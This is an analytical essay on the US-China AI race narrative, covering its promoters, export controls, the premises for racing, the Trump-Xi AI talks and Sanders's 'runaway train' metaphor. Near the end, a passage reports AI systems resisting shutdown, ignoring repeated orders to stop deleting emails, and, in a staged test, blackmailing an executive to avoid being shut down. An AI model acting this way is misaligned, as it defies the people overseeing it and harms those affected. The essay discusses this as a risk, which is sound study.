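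Two essays published in 2024 turned these ideas into strategies. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that China's rulers would eventually grasp the importance of AGI, and warned that the free world might not survive losing to them. To stay ahead, he wanted America to put a trillion dollars into computing power and electricity. Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. According to Transformer's summary, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and threaten them with a superior military equipped with AI if they did not.

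In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety is *d*/*e*, the gap between the rivals divided by their enmity. The entente could increase both. If the chip limits work, they widen the gap, which lets the leader take more care. But a government that expects an ultimatum has good reason to see its rival's victory as a disaster, which raises enmity. If the strategy doubled both, the leader would be no more careful than before.

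In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI. In 2017 Altman had reportedly said that China already had such a programme.

### One model, several lessons

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Wang's "AI War" advertisement appeared the next day, with a link to a five-point plan for winning. David Sacks said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". Within days Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. A House committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt export controls and asked whether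 restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. People cited R1 to argue both for looser rules at home and for tighter limits on trade, but it probably persuaded few of them of a policy they hadn't already favoured.

*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and ordinary internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after the release. Much of the discussion was about the Nvidia H800, a reduced-specification chip that Nvidia built for sale in China and that DeepSeek used for training. American officials saw it as a leak in their controls. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, saw it as a sign that a blockade had failed, and celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead. Reddit users connected the chip with Nvidia's share price, after the company had lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one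 day. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

Liu and Widder argue that race talk helps to produce its own evidence. Officials invoke the race to justify export controls, and the controls lead Nvidia to make a weaker chip, the H800. A Chinese lab then does well with that chip, and officials cite the result as a reason for more controls. This is a fair account of what happened. But they also write that the race is not a fact that the commentary describes. Their comparison can't establish that, because it shows how people interpreted R1, which would have been a strong model whatever anyone said about it.

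Xinhua's celebration also complicates the question of who produces race talk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He means the specific narrative that China is racing to superintelligence and through it to lasting dominance. A state news agency can boast that China has taken the lead with one model without making that claim.

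### The changing meaning of victory

In February 2025 JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. In May Ted Cruz held a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He said that America "has to beat China", and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "we want to win against China". Altman, testifying at the hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". At the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, China had also served as an example of how not to regulate. Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia AI, had cautioned senators against copying China's state-driven approach.

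By then the administration had begun to define winning the race differently. In remarks published by the White House, Trump declared at a summit in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it". The same month he signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists the components as hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming. This is Sacks's idea of victory, in which the world runs on American technology rather than China's. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the change came because American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the chip controls, and because the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have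 contained it.

| When | Who | What falling behind or winning meant | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Zuckerberg | Losing ground to Chinese technology companies | Room to innovate without new restrictions |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Being unprepared for a rival's AI, especially in defence | Research money, military AI, limits on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner and Amodei | Democracies getting powerful AI first | More computing power, fewer chips for China |
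| 2025 | Sacks | The world using American technology | Exports and lighter regulation |

The change matters most for chips. Selling advanced chips to China helps a rival if the race is to AGI, but helps America win if the race is for market share. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than a China with every incentive to make its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the administration's decision to let Nvidia's H200 chips into China, under certain conditions, as a sign that the United States hasn't raced consistently, though by Sacks's definition it has.

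The meaning of victory did not shift neatly from AGI to market competition. Zuckerberg was already talking about market competition in 2018, so in some ways the later meaning was a return to an earlier one. AGI also remained part of the discussion. Liu and Widder note that by autumn 2026 the White House was calling the subject of its talks with China "superintelligence", although Sriram Krishnan had earlier dismissed imminent AGI as "effectively proven wrong".

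The recommended domestic policy changed much less. In January 2025 Sacks argued that R1 had shown how close the Chinese were, so America should cut regulations. By December Trump was writing that America was "beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race" but would lose its lead if fifty states had a say in the rules, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. The argument for deregulation doesn't depend much on China's position, since it was made both when China was described as close and when it was described as well behind.

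### The race without the labs

For most of this period the heads of the frontier labs and the administration at least agreed that there was a race. On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, he said America was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did not specify what winning meant, so the phrase fits Aschenbrenner's race for AGI and Sacks's race for customers equally well, which may be part of its appeal.

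Trump also suggested that winning the race would itself help with the risks of AI. On Monday he posted six times on the subject. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, described opponents of AI and data centres as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and attacked Amodei by name. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) thinks the story of AI suits Trump's instincts almost perfectly, with a race America is winning, enormous construction projects, a booming stock market and experts telling him no.

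Other politicians kept both metaphors. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but without giving up America's edge over China. The Internet Governance Project (2026) had observed that summer that many of the main players want to believe both narratives, although the policies conflict. That weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also wrote that AI was "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their hacking abilities.

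### What companies asked for

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how the technology industry has used the China story to get what it wants from government. One of the four wrote Transformer's article, which draws on the paper. According to the article, the co-authors trace the story through advertisements, white papers, lobbying and congressional testimony, and connect it to the export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation that its promoters sought. They find that the story survived changes of government and even reversals of policy, supporting the containment of China under Biden and the sale of American technology abroad under Trump.

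Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose firm paid for the campaign against California's safety-testing bill, wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Samm Sacks describes it as an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

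OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the AI Action Plan is the clearest single case. It set "American-led AI built on democratic principles" against "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", and brought China into every policy proposal, according to Transformer. Three of those proposals show how much the strength of the connection can vary:

- OpenAI wanted the government to speed up the building of data centres. Here the link to China is short, because computing power really does limit what a lab can train and how many people can use the result.
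- It wanted government agencies to adopt more AI. That might make the state more capable, but the first effect would be a very large customer for companies like OpenAI.
- It wanted looser copyright restrictions on training data. If Chinese developers can train on whatever they like, American labs may need the same material. They could also pay for it, so the comparison with China doesn't show that they need it free.

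*The New York Times* sued OpenAI over its use of newspaper articles in December 2023, more than a year before R1. OpenAI would surely have wanted a copyright exemption even without competition from China.

Examples like these show that companies find the argument useful, but they are weaker evidence of how much it achieved. They don't show how often the same companies lobbied successfully without mentioning China, or whether officials who already feared China would have acted differently if companies hadn't mentioned it.

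### Belief and interest

At the hearings of 2023 and 2024, senators took up the theme of American values after industry witnesses had introduced it. This order suggests industry influence, but the senators had plenty of other reasons to worry about China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the framing largely to officials and policy pundits who see AI as central to national security and ideological competition. It also reports critics' view that the story serves technology firms and defence contractors. The two explanations are compatible, because generals who want better software and companies that want to sell it can make the same argument once economic and security goals merge. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that merging these goals itself benefits American AI firms by winning them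 government patronage.

The most useful evidence for telling motives apart is what people say when it costs them money. Anthropic's support for chip controls is a poor test, since the controls hold back its Chinese competitors and Anthropic has no chips to sell. Nvidia's opposition is also a poor test, since the controls limit its chip sales. The September 2026 call for a slowdown is a better one. Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and the simplest answer is that their leaders are worried. A less flattering possibility is that they want a general slowdown because it would protect the companies already in front. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI.

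Biden's officials sounded more alarmed in private than in public, which suggests they were sincere, since someone exaggerating a threat for effect should do the opposite. But officials who brief reporters on background still have an audience in mind. People can also have a reason to exaggerate in private, as when Altman reportedly asked for money during a private briefing in 2017.

A third kind of evidence is whether the belief or the stake came first. Matheny studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked on policy towards China. Aschenbrenner published his essay before he launched his fund, so he seems to have invested in what he already believed, although the $1.5 billion fund gives him a strong reason not to change his mind. Zuckerberg's warning came after he had courted Beijing, which looks more self-interested, but he may have learned something about Chinese competition in the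 meantime.

People close to both administrations have financial ties to the technology industry. Transformer reports that Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology appointees, was a managing director at Scale AI. The investor Peter Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally.

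The money on the Biden side came largely from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that argued for chip controls. It also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

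The same foundation, Transformer's main funder, also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist, as the article discloses. The article criticises organisations that share its funder, which makes that criticism more believable. But a foundation concerned with global catastrophes has an interest in the wider argument, because safety rules are harder to pass when opponents can cite the race with China.

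## Whether there is a race with China that America must win

A company can profit from an argument that is also sound, so the motives of the people who promote the race with China don't settle whether America should run it. The argument for racing has four premises:

1. China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. If America holds back, China will take the lead.
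4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of an accident that comes with going fast.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" comes close to defending all four. In "Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race," Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, lists much the same ideas as the basis of Washington's strategy. He grants that the competition is real but thinks Washington understands it incompletely.

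The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. Someone who thought each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all four a chance of about 24%. Defenders of racing can answer that a 24% chance of lasting domination by a rival is worth a huge effort to avoid. That is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it should take similarly small chances of an AI catastrophe just as seriously.

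People can want America to stay ahead in technology without accepting the case for a race to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a general technological advantage over China as the dominant goal in American politics, and argues that pursuing it need not include such a race. The contest for market share that David Sacks describes doesn't depend on AGI either.

### What China is trying to build

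The best evidence of Chinese ambition comes from companies. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer. There are some signs of state interest too. Beijing has an institute devoted to general AI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think Beijing is more committed to AGI than most China specialists believe, and that it is backing approaches other than large language models. Aschenbrenner's claim is a prediction, so evidence about China's present plans can't refute it.

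The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it is a plan to spread a technology through existing industries. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems, and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach. In the *People's Daily*, the country's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

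According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and it thought about AI the same way six years ago.

Even the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington set a fairly modest target. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in today's dollars. The data company Statista expects the world market to reach $827 billion by then, with $224 billion of it in the United States. If China hit its target exactly, it would have less than a quarter of the market and still trail America. Obsolete argues that the target reflects planning for ordinary industrial growth rather than for AGI, which some forecasters think could more than double income per person every year.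 The plan is good evidence of what officials had in mind in 2017, but weaker evidence of what they have in mind in 2026, because it was drafted before ChatGPT existed.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to "industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus".

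Chan's two causes have different implications. Chinese labs may go on spending less if the reason is Beijing's preference for useful applications, but if the reason is a shortage of advanced chips, they may start racing as soon as they can get enough. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI leans towards the shortage, at least for the labs. She says betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense with fewer chips and less capital. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that true AGI needs a body and has to interact with the physical world. If they and their backers are serious, a count of data centres will miss part of the Chinese effort.

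Transformer's most telling observation is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. This is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba will fail to build AGI with private money. Washington hasn't centralised computing power either, and private American labs are pursuing AGI anyway.

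In October 2026 Beijing looked more like a strategic rival when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas. But foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A government that thought it was building a decisive weapon would probably not let its companies give away so much of the design. Still, the draft shows that Beijing now considers some AI too valuable, or too dangerous, to export without permission.

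The premise is about half right. Several Chinese companies want AGI, and their government supports AI generously, but there is very little public evidence that China has a national project to reach superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* draws the same contrast between China's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

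### Whether a lead would last

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones, and American labs had stronger models they hadn't released.

In most industries, a lead of a few months matters little. AI may be different because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research. Suppose AI capability doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has about 70% of the leader's capability. Now suppose that AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month. If the rival is still six months behind, the leader is 64 times as capable. This is the strongest form of Aschenbrenner's case, and it doesn't require the lead to grow beyond six months.

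The ratio of 64 would last as long as progress kept up its new pace, and would shrink once progress slowed. The advantage would therefore be permanent only if growth never ran into limits, or if the leader used those months to stop the rival catching up. Arbel and Tokson's point about chips and electricity is relevant to the first possibility. An article in Lawfare adds that competitors quickly copy AI knowledge and can distil it by training their own model on the outputs of a better one. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1, which suggests how fast ideas can spread, although a lab that kept its best model secret and used it only for research would give competitors less to copy.

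To stop a rival by force, the leading country would have to overcome the rival's nuclear weapons, and experts disagree about whether AGI would make that possible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If China could still destroy American cities in retaliation, an American lead in AI would be very useful but not decisive.

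*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, they would have a strong reason to prevent that through sabotage or even war, and the reason would grow stronger as America came closer to winning. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that the winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. If states expected to gain less from winning, all of them would be safer, including the leader.

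### What American restraint would cost

Donald Trump has defended the third premise in practice. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues more specifically that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument doesn't need AGI or a finish line, because anyone defending a hospital network would want a better model than the attacker has.

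Whether restraint would lose America its lead depends on how much restraint there is and how large the lead is. The law described earlier would require three more months of testing before a release. If a lab stopped all other work during the tests and its rival didn't, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months. In practice the lab would continue its research during the tests, so it would lose less. But an indefinite halt by America alone would eventually give away a lead of any size.

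Chips make America's lead more durable than a comparison of models suggests. Bessent told CNBC in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips. The most advanced chip they could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they had ordered few. That week the Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent was defending his government's policy, so he had a reason to make China sound far behind, though the same officials usually have a reason to make it sound close. The shortage of orders is a mixed sign for the United States, because AsiaOne quotes Bessent attributing it to China's effort to build its own supply. If that effort succeeds, the American advantage will shrink.

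Slowing American AI development would also slow Chinese labs, to the extent that they advance by copying and distilling American models. If all Chinese progress came that way, an American pause would slow both countries equally, and if none of it did, China would gain a month on the United States for every month of the pause. The actual share is somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it well.

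Unilateral restraint is the hardest to defend, but most advocates of slowing down want China to slow down too. If both countries agreed to do so, the claim that America must win a race would be much weaker, and the question would be whether either country could verify that the other was complying.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an accident

*Against racing to AGI* records Altman and Amodei's argument that democracies should build AGI first. The argument has an obvious appeal because China is a one-party state, and a technology that could run surveillance, policing and an army with few people would make such a state harder for its own citizens and other countries to resist.

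But the premise also depends on how bad a Chinese lead and a catastrophe would each be, and on how much racing changes the chance of each. Let *r* be how much racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead, and *q* how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe. Let *e* be the badness of a Chinese lead as a fraction of the badness of a catastrophe, which is roughly what enmity measures in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Racing is worth it when *r* × *e* is greater than *q*.

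Suppose racing would cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 30% to 10%, so *r* is 0.2. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe (*e* = 1) should accept up to 20 percentage points of added catastrophic risk, but only 2 if they think it would be a tenth as bad. If the catastrophe is human extinction, *e* seems very unlikely to be close to 1, because humanity has survived many dictatorships.

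This formula also links the fourth premise to the other three. If Beijing isn't seeking superintelligence, or if American labs would stay ahead even while testing carefully, then *r* is small and racing achieves little. If a lead isn't decisive, a Chinese lead would do less harm, so *e* is smaller. Someone who becomes less sure of one premise should therefore often become less sure that the bargain is worthwhile, even if their view of China's government hasn't changed.

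*China won't win the AI race* concludes that a similar argument can give some justification for racing if its assumptions are carefully chosen and the two countries don't coordinate. The essay calls the argument "sloppy" and criticizes its supporters for showing no regret, when they ought to find racing "tremendously regretful" and look for a way out. It also questions whether an American victory would make the world less authoritarian, even though a Chinese victory would probably make it more so, an issue that advocates of racing tend to pass over. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* similarly observes that plans to spread American values through AI assume that those values are better for other countries, or don't consider what would be good for them.

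A more moderate version of the argument may be the most persuasive. Suppose that AI never brings a decisive advantage but does bring steady economic, industrial and military gains, and that people can control it. *China won't win the AI race* attributes something like this view to many officials and investors, and says it looks like even more reason to race. That seems right, because *q* is then close to zero and even a small advantage is worth having. But the contest is then an ordinary one between large economies, and a country that fell behind one year could try to catch up the next. People who hold this view can't also argue for urgency by claiming that the free world's survival is at stake.

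### How talk of a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge raised the possibility that talk of a race could help bring about a real one. They wrote that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and states like China announcing plans to lead in AI. One risk they considered was that developers would cut corners.

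By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached a sharper conclusion. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes, and the race to AGI that does exist is mostly one that American companies are running against each other. The word "dangerous" in the title refers to what might happen next. The process would go roughly like this:

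1. American officials and executives announce that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world.
2. They act on the announcement by restricting chips, building faster and resisting safety rules.
3. Chinese officials hear the announcement and see the restrictions. They can't be sure whether the Americans are sincere, but they have to plan for the possibility that America will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them.
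4. Beijing gives AGI more money and priority, and Chinese advocates of caution lose influence.
5. Americans point to Beijing's new effort as proof that they were right, and the cycle begins again.

This is a security dilemma that starts when people describe the situation as a race. The description becomes true even if no one lies or acts irrationally.

There is reasonable evidence that the early steps have happened. American officials have made the announcement and restricted the chips, and the restrictions have given Chinese companies a reason to build their own. The weak orders that Bessent described are consistent with this. The Chinese participant's complaint in Shanghai about the AI Action Plan is an example of the fourth step, but it is only one person's account. The state security minister's article about AI as a battleground may be another sign of it.

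Evidence that Beijing has changed what it is trying to build would matter most, but it is harder to find. Neither the Five-Year Plan's noncommittal mention of general AI nor the draft export controls amount to a crash programme. The controls resemble American ones, which might mean that Beijing is responding in kind, though its commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim.

Even if such a programme began, it would be hard to blame American rhetoric for it. Chinese leaders can see what American models do, and a model that finds security holes in foreign software would alarm them even if American politicians said nothing. They also respond to policies, and a chip ban hurts Chinese labs whatever reason Washington gives for it. Rhetoric probably matters most for how Beijing interprets those models and policies. A ban that officials present as a narrow military precaution leaves more room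 for compromise than the same ban presented as part of a bid for "global dominance". Supporters of the self-fulfilling account can point to a plausible mechanism and some early signs, but the outcome they predict has not occurred so far.

### What came of the Trump–Xi talks

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI safety on and off since 2024, which suggests that they are not both fully committed to a race for dominance. Officials met in Geneva in May of that year to discuss AI risk, following a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping the previous November, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs'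 *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for China Analysis's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration.

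Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, predicted that the first meeting would solve no major problems but might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

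On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, but it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

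The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The American title is therefore not evidence that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence in the technical sense, or that the two governments have begun to negotiate about it.

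Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told CNBC that they had gone further and agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. This would greatly extend the 2024 nuclear understanding, but its scope is uncertain. In the same interview, Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" ones. An army that lets machines pick thousands of small targets would break the first version but might comply with the second. He didn't explain what would count as involvement.

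Beijing's account was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions no military agreement. It quotes Xi calling on the two countries to coordinate on security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

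None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that in September both leaders rebuffed calls from American technology executives to slow down. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two sides could reach it. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs remain unsettled, and chip controls still cause friction.

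## The runaway train: what the metaphor says and asks for

On 29 April 2026, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to restart official talks on AI, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public panel at the Capitol with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, joined by video from China. Sanders opened by warning that humanity could lose control of AI if it became smarter than people. He said that the world's wealthiest and most influential people were "building a runaway train with no brakes", and that by their own admission they don't understand how it works or know where it is heading. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American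 Computer Scientists* (2026) ran the runaway train line directly under its headline.

Xue disputed the rival metaphor, calling the story of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He argued that disruptive innovation has overturned the order of companies in other industries, so today's leading American and Chinese companies may not stay ahead. But he still described a global race to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, which is close to what others call a race to the top. Xue's official role gives him a reason to play down the rivalry, and by September China's minister of state security was calling AI a battleground.

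Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted his remark about the global standard before the event and objected to "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Xue's proposal was fairly modest. He suggested "safe zones" in which American and Chinese scientists would work together on safety standards and protocols. Five months later, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to China, though he could fairly say that a government negotiating is different from a senator taking advice.

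Sanders seems to be the main politician who uses the train. Others use related images, such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, who worried about AI running away. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and Sanders's partner on legislation, prefers to say that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". That comparison suggests inspections more than an emergency stop. Journalists mix the images freely. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* described companies as racing to build and Sanders as wanting to "pump the brakes".

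### The parts of the train

| Part | What it stands for | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Money and computing power | Well. Sanders said four companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centres in 2026, or about $40 billion every three weeks |
| Speed | How fast AI improves and spreads | Fairly well, though no single instrument measures it |
| Track | The route that AI development takes | Badly. Rails fix a route in advance, and Sanders says that nobody knows the destination |
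| Brakes | Ways to halt an AI system, or the companies building it | Partly. The technical brakes are unreliable and the legal ones mostly don't exist yet |
| Driver | The heads of the labs | Partly. Each runs a company, but none sets the overall pace |
| Passengers | Everyone else | Well, except that these passengers can vote |

Sanders quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expects the AI revolution to be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two and concluded that AI could have 100 times the impact. But ten times the change in a tenth of the time means 100 times as much change per year, and only ten times as much in total. The yearly rate is arguably the better number for his purpose, since it determines how long a legislature has to react.

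The brakes are the most important part of the metaphor, and "no brakes" covers two separate problems. The first is whether people can halt an AI system that is already running. Krueger explained to the panel why that might be hard. Companies are building agents, AI systems that work for long periods without supervision, and researchers can't yet reliably give them the right goals. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Krueger gave the example of a researcher at Meta who asked an AI to tidy an inbox. The AI began deleting all the emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop.

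Tegmark also cited an experiment in which an AI learned that an executive was going to shut it down, found evidence in the company's email of an affair, and threatened to reveal it. Researchers had set up the scenario to see what the model would do, so the result is better evidence of what such a system can do than of how often it would do it.

The other problem is whether anyone can stop companies from building the next system. The obstacle there is political, because data centres need land, permits, electricity and chips, and a government could withhold any of them. An AI might one day be beyond anyone's control while governments could still regulate the industry that made it.

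No one controls a runaway train, yet Sanders says exactly who is to blame. The word "building" resolves this apparent contradiction. The train is still being built, so its owners are in control now and will lose control later. If the metaphor is taken literally, though, the obvious response to an unfinished train with no brakes is to stop building it.

Each company may also control its own AI development while nobody controls the overall pace. Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, according to the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March. Executives who each feel unable to slow down alone can produce a speed that none of them would have chosen. On this account, the race makes the train run away, and the two metaphors describe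 the same situation from different perspectives.

### Brake, steer or get off

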